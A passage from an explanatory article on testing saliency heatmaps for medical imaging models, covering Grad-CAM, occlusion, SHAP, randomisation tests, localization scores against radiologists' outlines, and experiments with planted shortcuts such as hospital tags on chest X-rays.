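The map is brightest over the ribs, yet a small change in filter 1's response there would not affect the score. Only the token raised the score. The averaging step causes the error, because filter 1 affects the score at only one position but Grad-CAM applies its averaged weight at every position. This can't happen in a network that averages each feature map over all positions before a single final layer, because the gradient is then the same everywhere. But Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM to work on other networks too. The ReLU also discards negative values, so the bottom-left cell, which counted against the disease, looks on the finished map as if it had no influence.

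Real feature maps are larger than two by two, but still coarse. Selvaraju and colleagues' maps were 14 by 14. According to The Decoder's report on a test of heatmaps for chest X-rays, software stretches maps of this size over images that are typically 2,000 by 2,000 pixels. Each cell covers about 143 by 143 pixels. A token 60 pixels wide fills less than a fifth of one cell, and smoothing between cells spreads the highlight until it is nearly 300 pixels across. The reader sees a warm-colored corner but can't tell whether the token, the shoulder or the edge of the film caused it.

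A heatmap can also fail to show a small object. In the MICCAI tutorial, a network relied on an 8-by-8-pixel marker in the corner of a 64-by-64-pixel image. In the one image tested, Grad-CAM put 2.0% of its total colour on the marker, compared with 1.6% for a uniformly coloured map.

### Covering parts of the image

Occlusion, which needs no gradients, covers one patch of the image, runs the model again and records how far the score drops, then moves the patch and repeats. The tutorial slides an 8-pixel patch across the 64-pixel image in steps of 4, which takes 15 × 15 = 225 runs of the model. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that Grad-CAM needs only one run forwards and part of one backwards. Occlusion takes more computation, but it measures a real change in the model's output. In the tutorial, it put nearly all its colour on the marker that Grad-CAM missed, though it was helped by using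 a patch exactly as large as the marker.

Occlusion works badly if the image contains the same information in more than one place. Many separate regions of Zech and colleagues' X-rays were each enough to identify the hospital. Covering any one of them would leave the others, so an occlusion map of the network that identified the hospital might show almost no influence anywhere. A covered image is also unlike anything in the training data, so the score may change because of the grey square rather than what it hides.

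SHAP, a method from game theory, deals with duplicate cues by considering different combinations of regions. Suppose a token and a line of text each raise the score by 0.6 alone, and together they also raise it by only 0.6. Covering either one doesn't change the score, so occlusion gives both a value of zero. SHAP adds them in both possible orders. Whichever comes first gets 0.6 and the other gets 0, so each averages 0.3. With dozens of regions there are too many combinations to try, so practical versions use a sample or an approximation.

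LIME divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels and hides many different combinations of them. It then fits a simple model that predicts the imaging model's score from which patches are visible, and highlights the patches that most affect the simple model's prediction. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* warns that LIME's results can change with its settings.

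### From numbers to colours

Each of these methods produces a grid of numbers, which the display software converts to colours. Many displays scale each map separately so that its largest value gets the hottest colour. The tutorial does this too, and warns that weak and strong explanations then look equally intense. Maps with maximums of 1.8 and 0.018, for example, both get a patch of the same red. Comparing images therefore requires one colour scale for all of them.

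A display threshold can hide a shortcut. In the worked example, the token's value is 56% of the maximum, so a display that hides values below 60% of the maximum would show only the ribs. A 15% cut-off, which Selvaraju and colleagues used to draw boxes around objects, would show both the token and the ribs. Some displays also ignore the sign of each value, so a region that lowered the score gets the same colour as one that raised it.

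### A place without a reason

All the methods above show where the model's score was sensitive, under their different definitions of sensitivity, but not which property of the region mattered. Red on the lower lung may mean that the model detected a hazy patch there. It may also mean that the model measured the image's texture, brightness or sharpness, which vary between scanners, and that the lower lung happened to be a good place to measure them. Two models could produce the same map for these different reasons.

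Some other methods look for properties. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* describes one that starts with example images of a concept, such as lung nodules with spiky edges, and a set of contrasting images. A simple classifier finds how the network represents the two sets differently, and the software then calculates how often more of that property would raise the score. This can separate texture from shape, which a heatmap can't do, but only for properties that someone has thought of and collected examples for.

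### Randomising the weights or the labels

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests of whether a method's heatmaps change when the network has learned nothing useful.

In the first test, the tester replaces the network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the image, and makes a new map after each step. By the end the network can't classify anything, so the map should have changed a great deal. In the second, the tester shuffles the training labels and trains a new network on them. Adebayo and colleagues' networks memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. If maps from such a network look like those from one trained on the correct labels, they can't explain the link between images and labels.

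Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, gave nearly the same map no matter how many layers were random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects and needs no training. Chest X-rays are full of edges, such as ribs, heart borders and tubes, so a map like this could look detailed and anatomically sensible for any model.

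After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, the integrated gradients heatmap for a photograph of a bird still showed the bird's outline. The ranking of pixels by importance also stayed similar if they ignored the sign of each value, but with the signs included, the correlation between the old and new rankings fell to zero almost immediately. So the values depended on the model, but a display that ignores their signs would hide this.

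Anyone who has the model's weights can run the first test with a few lines of code. In the MICCAI tutorial, the gradient map for one child's chest X-ray had a correlation of 0.04 with the map from a fully random network. When only the final classifying layers were random, the correlation was 0.34. The tutorial makes every map for the same class. Otherwise, the map might change only because the random network predicted a different class.

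Results have been less consistent for radiology models. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tried the weight test on eight common methods. Five failed on a set of pneumothorax X-rays, but only two on a set of pneumonia X-rays. An auditor therefore can't assume that a method that passed on one model and set of images will pass on another.

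### Objections to the randomisation tests

One objection is that the verdict depends on how the tester measures similarity. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that some of Adebayo and colleagues' measures distinguished clearly between maps that looked much the same to the eye. Grad-CAM passed the tests overall, but on one measure of visual structure its maps stayed about as similar as those of guided backpropagation, which failed. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight test to a vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, and found that one correlation measure fell more steeply than another when the final layer was random.

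Adebayo and colleagues used several measures for this reason and acknowledged that there is no settled way to measure what people see. Using several seems reasonable as long as testers report all the ones they tried. A map that clinicians will look at shouldn't pass because of a numerical difference that people can't see.

Another objection is that maps of trained and random networks may look similar even when the method is faithful to the model. A random network still has an architecture, and random filters respond differently to an edge than to a plain background, so even a faithful map of a random network might show edges. Integrated gradients also multiplies by the image itself (minus the baseline), which preserves outlines. Adebayo and colleagues discuss both effects and found the second especially strong on handwritten digits. Those images are black apart from the digit, so nearly all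 the colour in the map falls on the digit.

Adebayo and colleagues reply that the tests assess a method for a particular purpose. If a trained and an untrained network give the same heatmap, the heatmap is no use for debugging, whatever the reason for the similarity. This would be a weak defence of a test that used only digits, because a method that fails on digits might still tell models apart on X-rays, where every region contains something to see.

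### Repeating the map across retrained models

Training starts from random weights, so a developer who trains the same network twice gets two slightly different models, often with nearly equal accuracy. Arun and colleagues measured how consistent heatmaps were between such pairs, which they call repeatability, and between networks of different designs, which they call reproducibility. They compared the heatmap methods with localization networks, which learn from images on which experts have marked the disease. Most heatmap methods were less consistent than these networks on both measures.

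Low repeatability doesn't prove that the maps are wrong. If one copy of the network relies more on the drain and the other more on the lung edge, faithful maps of the two copies will differ. But low repeatability limits what an auditor can infer from a single model. If the developer retrains the model for an update, the auditor has to make new maps, because the old ones may not apply.

### Altering the image

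Retraining and randomising require access to the model's internals. A hospital that buys a finished product rarely has that access, but it can still alter the images. If a small alteration changes the prediction a lot, the heatmap should usually change too, and if the prediction stays the same, so should the heatmap.

Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, tested this on 191,229 chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection and 7,022 brain MRI images used to classify tumours. They examined seven heatmap methods, including plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, on networks they had trained themselves. They also examined a research prototype from a commercial vendor.

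The researchers made two kinds of altered image. One was designed to change the prediction, to test whether the map changed too (sensitivity). The other was designed to change the map, to test whether the map stayed the same when the prediction did (robustness). For each altered image, they measured how much the prediction and the map had changed. A later technical summary, *Prediction–Saliency Correlation (PSC) for evaluating saliency methods in radiology AI* (2025), defines the PSC as the correlation between the sizes of these two changes. A PSC of 1 means that the map and the prediction always changed in proportion, and 0 means that they showed no such relationship.

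On the chest X-rays, the highest PSC for any method was 0.25 for sensitivity (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.38) and 0.12 for robustness (0.0 to 0.25). Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that is associated with the other, so even 0.25 corresponds to only about 6%. Zhang and colleagues had no access to the internals of the vendor's prototype, but they still found alterations that lowered its AUC by 8.6% without affecting its heatmaps.

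Two radiologists then tried to identify the altered images in 270 pairs of chest X-rays. They were right less than 44.8% of the time, while guessing between two images would be right about half the time. A clinician would therefore get no warning from the X-ray, and possibly none from the heatmap, that the prediction had changed.

These figures come from adversarial alterations, which software searched for to expose the method's weaknesses. Ordinary differences between patients or scanners may do less harm. A low sensitivity score also doesn't prove that a gradient map is wrong. In the two-pixel model above, the gradient is the same for every image, so the map stays the same when the model's output changes, yet it describes the model perfectly. But the result does mean that a clinician can't take a normal-looking map as a sign that the model is behaving normally on a particular patient.

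Ordinary image damage is closer to what a hospital would encounter. Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues tested ten heatmap methods on eight networks and three medical image collections in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, using JPEG compression, reduced contrast and speckle noise as well as deliberate attacks. The maps were often unstable, even after changes too small for a person to see. Some methods resisted attacks clearly better than others, but there was no clear ranking for ordinary damage. Some methods kept the colour in the right area, while others better preserved the values of individual pixels. The area probably matters more to a clinician, because a patch that shifts by a few pixels still marks the same structure.

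Stability alone doesn't show that a heatmap depends on the model. An edge detector gives almost the same picture after a small change to the image, and it doesn't use the model at all. In the tutorial, integrated gradients was more stable under slight noise than plain gradients (an average correlation of 0.86 against 0.74 on one image), but Adebayo and colleagues had found that integrated gradients maps keep much of the image's outline when the weights are random. An auditor therefore needs to check both stability and dependence on the model.

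### What a pass permits

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes the weight test as a necessary condition that even the simplest explanation method should meet. Auditors should not use a method to look for shortcuts in a model if it clearly fails the test on that model. If the method passes, they can start interpreting its maps, but passing does not establish that the maps are reliable.

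The tests compare a trained network with a random one, and these differ greatly. An auditor needs to distinguish between two trained networks, one that detects a collapsed lung and one that detects a chest drain. Randomising the weights would change the heatmaps of both, so a model that depends entirely on drains could pass as easily as a sound one. Experiments with planted shortcuts can test whether a heatmap method separates the two, and checking whether its colour falls on the disease requires images that experts have marked.

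A heatmap method can pass these tests and still leave an influential region uncoloured. Grad-CAM passed Adebayo and colleagues' tests but almost entirely missed the marker in the tutorial.

Two methods can also both pass the check and still disagree about the same image, with one highlighting a mass in the lung and the other the edge of the picture. The map that looks wrong may be the more useful one for finding shortcuts. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* advises against choosing the map that fits clinical expectations, and recommends checking the validation data and raising the discrepancy with the vendor or the hospital's informatics team.

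## Measuring whether the heatmap falls on the disease

Clinicians usually check a heatmap by seeing whether it highlights the disease. A localization audit does this for a whole set of images and produces a score. Radiologists outline the disease on each X-ray, and software measures how well the highlighted region matches the outline.

### Scoring the overlap

A heatmap has a value at every pixel, so the auditor first sets a threshold and counts every pixel above it as highlighted. Many audits use Otsu's method, which picks the threshold that best separates high values from low ones. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both the highlighted region and the diseased region divided by the number in either.

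Suppose a lesion covers 100 pixels, the highlighted area covers 400, and they share 80. Together they cover 400 + 100 − 80 = 420 pixels, so the IoU is only 80 ÷ 420, or about 0.19, even though the map covers four fifths of the lesion. If a highlight of this size covered the whole lesion, the IoU would still be only 100 ÷ 400 = 0.25. A coarse method like Grad-CAM therefore can't score well on small lesions, wherever its highlight falls. Some audits use the Dice score instead, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. In this example it is 160 ÷ 500 = 0.32, so IoU and Dice scores aren't directly comparable.

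The other common measure, the hit rate or "pointing game", counts an image as a hit if the hottest pixel is inside the outline. In the example, the hottest pixel could be among the 80 shared pixels or the 320 outside the lesion, so the map could be a hit or a miss with the same IoU. The measure also ignores the rest of the map. If the hottest pixel is on the lesion, the map scores a hit even when a metal token in the corner is almost as hot, which an auditor looking for shortcuts would want to know.

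Large findings are easier to hit by chance, and some findings nearly always appear in the same place. In *Beyond Diagnosis*, Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2025) laid a grid over chest X-rays, told several language models which abnormality was present, and prompted them to choose the cell that showed it best. Random choices would have been right 11.9% of the time on average. For an enlarged heart, GPT-4 was right 89.1% of the time, but it consistently chose cells in the centre of the image, which a model could do without analysing the patient's heart.

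### Heatmaps against radiologists

Most recent audits build on CheXlocalize, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford that its creators published with a test of heatmaps in 2022. Two radiologists outlined ten findings on 668 test X-rays from 500 patients:

- airspace opacity and consolidation (hazy or solid patches in the lung)
- atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue)
- pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and oedema
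- pneumothorax
- lung lesions
- an enlarged heart and a widened central chest
- support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes

Three other radiologists outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. Their scores measure how closely radiologists' marks agree, which is a fairer target for a heatmap than a perfect score.

The Stanford team tested seven heatmap methods and three convolutional network designs. They calculated the main overlap scores only on images where both the map and the radiologists marked the finding, to avoid penalising a map for the model's wrong answers. Grad-CAM generally did best, but its IoU was on average 24.0% lower than the radiologists', and its hit rate was 29.4% lower.

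The gap was largest for lung lesions, where Grad-CAM's IoU was 76.2% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate 65.9% lower. Across findings, overlap was worse when the abnormality was small, elongated or irregular. Grad-CAM's IoU was higher than the radiologists' for atelectasis and more than double theirs for consolidation. That probably reflects how much radiologists disagree about the edges of a hazy patch, because Grad-CAM's hit rate was not significantly higher than theirs for any finding.

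The result for support devices matters most for finding shortcuts, because these devices include chest drains. The model detected them with an AUC of 0.969, yet the hottest point of its map fell on a device only 35.5% of the time. Radiologists managed more than 90%. The model may have partly recognised the kind of patient who has devices, rather than the devices themselves. Either way, an auditor can't count on Grad-CAM to highlight a drain, even when the model detects devices very well.

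Overlap was also better when the model was more confident, but the link was modest (rank correlation 0.285 over all findings). Part of it may come from the method, because the team blanked the map whenever the model's probability was below a cut-off. When they measured hit rate instead of overlap, they found the link for only four of the ten findings. High confidence also does little to rule out a shortcut, because a model can be very confident about an answer based on a drain.

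### An average outline as a competitor

Arun and colleagues, whose randomisation tests appear above, also measured localization. As a baseline, they averaged all the expert outlines from their training and validation images and used the same average as the "heatmap" for every test image.

They scored the maps by the area under the precision-recall curve, which avoids choosing a single threshold for counting a pixel as highlighted. At each threshold, precision is the share of highlighted pixels that are diseased, and recall is the share of diseased pixels that are highlighted. The area summarises both across all thresholds, and a perfect score is 1.

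| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of eight heatmap methods | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average outline, the same for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained on expert outlines or boxes | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI, a method that scores whole regions instead of single pixels, significantly beat the average outline on either disease. But XRAI failed the weight test on both, which means its maps depended too little on what the model had learned. An auditor who chose a method by its localization score would still have chosen XRAI.

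Two other methods, SmoothGrad and a smoothed version of integrated gradients, matched the pneumonia boxes better with an untrained network than with a trained one. An untrained network has learned nothing about pneumonia, so its overlap with the boxes must come from the images and the method. When the goal is only to locate the disease, Arun and colleagues recommend training a network to do that.

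### Audits of newer models

Heatmaps from newer models still locate disease less accurately than radiologists do. On CheXlocalize images, Chapagai and colleagues found a Grad-CAM hit rate of 57.5% for a convolutional network and 38.1% for a vision transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. Hit rates varied widely by finding. The hottest point on the convolutional network's heatmap fell on an enlarged heart 96.4% of the time at the training hospital, but on pleural thickening (a thickened lining around the lung) only 5.3% of the time in Hanoi. The transformer's low score may be partly due to Grad-CAM, whose maps for that model agreed poorly with those from LIME and SHAP.

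Many chest X-ray foundation models learn from images paired with text and can map which regions of an image best match the name of a disease. *XBench* (Luo, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven such models on 12,601 cases from seven collections. The best, CARZero, had a hit rate of 83.7% on a pneumonia collection but 5.6% on a pneumothorax collection. Choosing the best threshold for each model, instead of a fixed one, raised the Dice score by 11.8 percentage points for one model and 0.4 for another.

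| Model tested on CheXlocalize images | How it marks a location | Hit rate | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network from the 2022 test, as reported by Gosai and colleagues | Grad-CAM | 59.9% | 80.1% |
| Convolutional network, Chapagai and colleagues | Grad-CAM | 57.5% | 88.8% |
| Vision transformer, Chapagai and colleagues | Grad-CAM | 38.1% | 88.8% |
| CARZero, Luo and colleagues | Match with the disease name | 33.4% | Not measured |
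| GPT-5, Gosai and colleagues | Names a grid cell | 49.7% | 80.1% |

These figures are only roughly comparable, because the studies averaged over different sets of findings. GPT-5's answer is also a different kind of evidence, because it shows where the model would place a disease when told that it is present, which may not be what the model uses to make a diagnosis.

Some models designed for localization do better. *AlphaRAD* (2026) reports higher hit rates than an earlier model, BioViL-T, on most findings. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026), a clinician asked an AI coding agent for a wrist fracture detector that would use the same map to detect and locate fractures. The map's hottest point fell inside the marked area for 96.3% of fractures.

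Fewer audits cover three-dimensional scans, where a map also has to highlight the right slice. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps from a three-dimensional network. Only 37 highlighted the slice containing the lesion, and none highlighted the lesion's core.

Luo and colleagues also have the best evidence that heatmap location reflects a model's quality. Across their seven models, those with higher AUCs tended to have higher hit rates (R² = 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect straight line). But the models ranged from CLIP, which learned from ordinary pictures, to specialised X-ray models, so the relationship may largely show that models trained on X-rays are better at everything to do with X-rays. It is weak evidence that hit rates could distinguish between two specialised models with similar AUCs,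 one of which relies on drains.

### Colour on the disease, with a shortcut behind it

When a heatmap highlights a drain beside a pneumothorax, the colour may well fall inside the outline of the disease. So may colour from a diffuse shortcut, such as a scanner's texture. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, adds that a map may overlap a lesion because of the image's structure, its preprocessing, or the network's design.

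Chapagai and colleagues found that colour concentrated on the chest was a poor guide to errors, and that its relationship to errors changed between hospitals. It separated the convolutional network's correct positive findings from its false alarms with an AUC of 0.484 at the training hospital, about the same as guessing, and 0.618 in Hanoi. When they also took the model's confidence into account, positive findings with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong at the training hospital but more often right in Hanoi.

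This failure is hard to attribute to an unfaithful map. In that network, the values of the full map, before Grad-CAM discards the negative ones, add up to the model's score apart from fixed constants, so the map shows how the score is divided over the last layer's grid. A false alarm gets its score from something in the chest that resembles disease, so its map looks much like that of a correct answer.

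Developers can also train a model to produce better-placed maps. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) did this with brain tumour MRI, and the hit rate rose from 27% to 36%. To check faithfulness, the study added or removed pixels in the order the map ranked them and measured how quickly the model's score changed. The maps did better on the test that added pixels and worse on the one that removed them, and a third faithfulness measure stayed the same. A clinician would see more colour on the tumours, but there was no consistent evidence that the maps reflected the model more accurately.

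### Colour off the disease, with a sound model

A map can also miss the disease when nothing is wrong with the model. The CheXlocalize team point out that a low localization score has three possible explanations, which the score alone can't distinguish: the model relies on the wrong thing and the map shows it, the model is sound and the map is wrong, or both are at fault. They call the second their "nightmare scenario" because a bad map might lead someone to reject a working model.

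The outline can also mislead, because radiologists mark where the disease is, and useful signs may lie elsewhere. For example, a large pneumothorax can push the heart towards the other side of the chest, and a model that used this sign would score lower for it.

### When better maps and better models part ways

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) began by assuming that models that avoid a shortcut would have better-placed heatmaps, and they tested this directly in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*.

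In one experiment, Viviano and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia, with the direction of the X-ray beam as the shortcut. In the training data, 90% of the pneumonia images had one beam direction, and the test data reversed this pattern. A network that relied on beam direction would do worse than guessing. They compared the heatmaps with boxes experts drew around the pneumonia and averaged the results over ten training runs.

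They also tried several ways to steer a network towards the area inside the boxes. GradMask penalises the network for large gradients outside the box. ActDiff scrambles everything outside the box and penalises the network if its internal representation of the image changes.

| Training | AUC | IoU of plain gradient map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no link between beam direction and pneumonia | 0.76 | 0.17 |
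| Ordinary, with the link | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| ActDiff, with the link | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask, with the link | 0.49 | 0.17 |

ActDiff removed much of the reliance on the shortcut, but its maps got slightly worse. GradMask restored the overlap to the level of the sound network, but its model did no better than guessing. An auditor who ranked the two by their maps would wrongly choose GradMask.

The two ordinary networks fit the usual assumption, as the one with the shortcut had the lower overlap. The same was true when Viviano and colleagues made the hospital a shortcut for detecting an enlarged heart. But an auditor normally has one model and no shortcut-free version to compare it with. An IoU of 0.10 alone doesn't show that a model is faulty, since another training method, used on data without the shortcut, produced networks with an IoU of 0.09 and an AUC of 0.65.

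On artificial images, models with better heatmaps did perform better. The task was to tell one cross from two, and the shortcut was a box in a bottom corner. This result makes sense because the box has a location in the image, unlike the direction of an X-ray beam. Viviano and colleagues similarly suggest that the cause of a model's failure at a new site may not always have a specific location in the image.

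This result warrants caution. The pneumonia networks learned from only 2,696 images, and completely reversing the pattern is a more severe change than most moves to a new hospital. The overlap scores were low throughout, so the maps may have been too poor to reveal a relationship that a better method would show. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that their training methods can't remove a shortcut inside the marked area. The experiment establishes that localization and freedom from shortcuts don't always occur together, but not how often one occurs without the other.

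In another case, ignoring a shortcut and locating the disease accurately seem to go together. Zhao and colleagues trained a pneumothorax model to ignore chest drains after a clinician warned that they could be a shortcut. Its AUC on images without drains rose at every hospital tested, and its maps fell on the pneumothorax more accurately than those of six medical foundation models. But the study didn't compare these maps with the same model's maps before the drain training, so it doesn't show that ignoring drains improved them.

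### Using a localization score in an audit

An auditor can use a localization score to judge whether a heatmap is fit to show clinicians where a disease is. This requires a separate score for each finding, because an average can combine near-perfect results on enlarged hearts with near-zero results on pleural thickening. Each score also needs points of comparison, such as chance, an average outline, the map of an untrained network, and another radiologist. Zhao and colleagues report hits as a multiple of chance (17.8 on one collection), which makes small and large findings easier to compare.

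The individual misses are more useful than the score for finding shortcuts. An auditor can collect the images where the colour falls far from the disease and look for something they share, such as a marker. If the colour is scattered, the map itself may be poor.

A high score shouldn't count as evidence that the model is free of shortcuts, and a low one shouldn't be enough to reject it. When the auditor already suspects an object such as a drain, experts can outline it as well as the disease, and software can measure how much of the heatmap's colour falls on each. If the map is fine enough, this would separate colour on the drain from colour on the collapsed lung. But Grad-CAM's hottest point rarely fell on a support device in the CheXlocalize test, so finding little colour on the drain would not rule out that the model relies on it.

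## Testing heatmaps on models with a planted shortcut

When a heatmap misses the disease, an auditor usually can't tell whether the model or the heatmap is at fault, because nobody knows for certain what the model uses. Experimenters can get around this by planting a shortcut, which allows two checks that studies of real shortcuts lack. They add an artificial cue, such as a hospital tag, to the training images with one label and train a model on them. If the model relies on the tag, a faithful heatmap of a tagged image must highlight it. They can also train a second model on images without the tag and check that its heatmaps of tagged images don't highlight it.

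### Making sure the model uses the cue

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted cues in two collections of X-rays and in photographs of ten dog breeds. The cues were a tag with the letters "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. One X-ray collection had 12,282 training images of hands, which the model had to sort into five stages of growth from infancy to after puberty. The researchers paired each cue with the pre-puberty class. The other collection had 5,778 training images of knees, graded from 0 to 4 for arthritis.

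Adding a tag to the training images doesn't guarantee that a model will use it, so the researchers calculated a "spurious score" for each model. They took untagged images that the model had not classified as pre-puberty, added the tag, and measured the fraction that the model then classified as pre-puberty. A model that scored above 0.85 for any cue counted as a shortcut model. A normal model had to score below 0.1 for every cue and every class.

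The comparison excluded models between the cut-offs. This keeps the two groups clearly apart, but it also means the shortcut models depended almost completely on the cue. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues' networks, which used chest drains along with real signs of a collapsed lung, could well have fallen between the cut-offs. A method that reveals near-total reliance on a tag might still miss a model that relies only partly on a drain.

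### Three comparisons between heatmaps

Adebayo and colleagues tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. To measure how alike two maps looked, they used the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. They made three comparisons:

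- For a known cue, they compared the shortcut model's map of a tagged image with an ideal map that colours only the tag. High similarity means that the method detects the cue.
- For an unknown cue, they compared the shortcut model's map of an untagged image with the normal model's map of the same image. High similarity means that a person who sees only untagged images gets no warning.
- For false alarms, they compared the two models' maps of the same tagged image. High similarity means that a normal model looks as if it relied on the tag. They also compared the normal model's map with the ideal map.

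The results for the hand X-rays were as follows.

| Cue and comparison | Good result | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known | High | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, unknown | Low | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm (two models) | Low | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag, false alarm (ideal map) | Low | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
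| Blur, known | High | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, unknown | Low | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm (two models) | Low | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

All four methods detected the tag reasonably well when the experimenters knew where to look, but none detected the blur. The blur covered a specific area, the background only, but the maps didn't match it.

Guided backpropagation has the best detection figure for the tag but the worst false alarms. Its maps resemble an edge detector's output, as the randomisation tests showed, and a printed tag is full of edges. An auditor needs a method that highlights the tag when the model uses it and not otherwise, so the gap between the known-cue figure and the false-alarm figure for the ideal map matters more than either alone. That gap is only 0.09 for plain gradients (0.65 against 0.56), 0.13 for SmoothGrad, 0.20 for guided backpropagation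 and 0.21 for integrated gradients. On the dog photographs, the gaps almost disappear. With plain gradients there, the normal model's maps were closer to the ideal shortcut map than the shortcut model's maps were (0.76 against 0.71).

The index may exaggerate the false alarms. An ideal map is dark except for a small tag, so any mostly dark map will match it over most of the image. Comparing the ideal map with a normal model's map of an untagged image would show how much of the similarity comes from these shared dark areas, but none of the three measures makes this comparison.

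### Other methods and other cues

Two years earlier, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) had reported a more encouraging result in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. They pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, and trained a network to tell birds from dogs. When shown only a background, the network named the matching animal 97% of the time, so it had learned the backgrounds. They then compared heatmaps from 15 methods with an ideal map that coloured the whole background and none of the animal. The similarity was between 0.44 and 0.70 for 13 of the methods, but below 0.1 for two variants of SmoothGrad. When they weighted the ideal map by a heatmap of the empty background, every method scored at least 0.78, but this test is easier because the reference is itself partly a heatmap.

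A marker on an X-ray is a much smaller target for a heatmap than a background that fills most of a photograph. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) planted more realistic cues in CheXpert chest X-rays and trained models to detect an enlarged heart. The cues were a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, and a slanting obstruction across the lower part of the image. They added each cue to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive training images and to none of the negative ones. The test images had the same mix, so the AUC rose with the share of positive images that had the cue, and almost reached 1 when all of them had it.

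Sun and colleagues mainly measured the share of the cue's pixels that were in the top 10% of heatmap values. If an image has 10,000 pixels and a tag covers 200 of them, a heatmap with 150 of the tag's pixels among the 1,000 highest scores 0.75, while a random map would score about 0.1. Colour elsewhere doesn't lower the score, since the model may use the heart as well as the tag. They calculated the score only on images where adding the cue changed the model's answer, so they knew the cue mattered for each of those images, not just for the model in general.

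SHAP did best among the methods that work on any finished model. It found the tag very well but did poorly on the bright lines, probably because it scores whole patches of the image and a small tag fits inside one patch. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation did poorly, and guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the model relied on the cue. This fits the false alarms in the hand X-rays, although guided backpropagation had looked best there when the cue was known. Attri-Net, a network that first makes a map for each disease and then bases its diagnosis on those maps alone, was the most consistent. A hospital can't apply it to a product it has already bought, because the developer has to build the model that way from the start.

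The choice of method also mattered in the MICCAI tutorial, where Grad-CAM almost entirely missed a planted corner marker. The tutorial's network correctly classified every test image with the marker and 67% of those without it. In the single image examined, plain gradients put 26% of their colour on the marker, SmoothGrad 27% and integrated gradients 57%. An auditor who used only Grad-CAM would probably not have noticed that the network depended on the marker.

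### Is there a warning when the cue is unknown?

All these scores depend on the experimenter knowing where the cue is. Adebayo and colleagues examined what happens when the auditor doesn't know, and concluded that the heatmaps give no reliable warning. Their figures for unknown cues support this conclusion less well than they suggest. They say a warning is unlikely when the shortcut and normal models' maps are highly similar. But for three of the four methods, the similarity on untagged hands was 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on their own scale. Only guided backpropagation, at 0.75, came close to a high value.

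Low similarity between the two kinds of models' heatmaps doesn't show that an auditor would get a warning either. Retraining alone can change a network's heatmaps, so two normal models might differ just as much. Adebayo and colleagues trained five models of each kind and could have measured this by comparing normal models with one another. Without that baseline, the similarity of 0.37 could reflect the shortcut or ordinary variation between models, so it can't establish the conclusion, though the conclusion may be right.

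Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, criticised the measures more directly. They created artificial heatmaps for a toy task, some ideal and some pure noise. On the known-cue measure, the ideal maps scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965. On the unknown-cue measure, the ideal maps scored 0.991 and the noise scored 0.996. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between images of random noise, so the similarity index probably depends a lot on how the software scales the maps.

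Cardozo and colleagues proposed testing whether a classifier can detect from a heatmap that the underlying model relies on a shortcut. They trained 100 shortcut models and 100 normal ones on pictures of simple shapes. They then trained the classifier on heatmaps from 70 models of each kind and tested it on heatmaps from the remaining 60. It was right 80% of the time when the shortcut was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise over the whole picture, compared with 50% for guessing.

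The classifier was also right 84% to 90% of the time on pictures that lacked the cue but belonged to the class that normally had it. These pictures correspond to the patient with a pneumothorax and no drain, whose heatmap seemed least likely to help. On pictures of the other classes without the cue, accuracy was only 59% to 69%.

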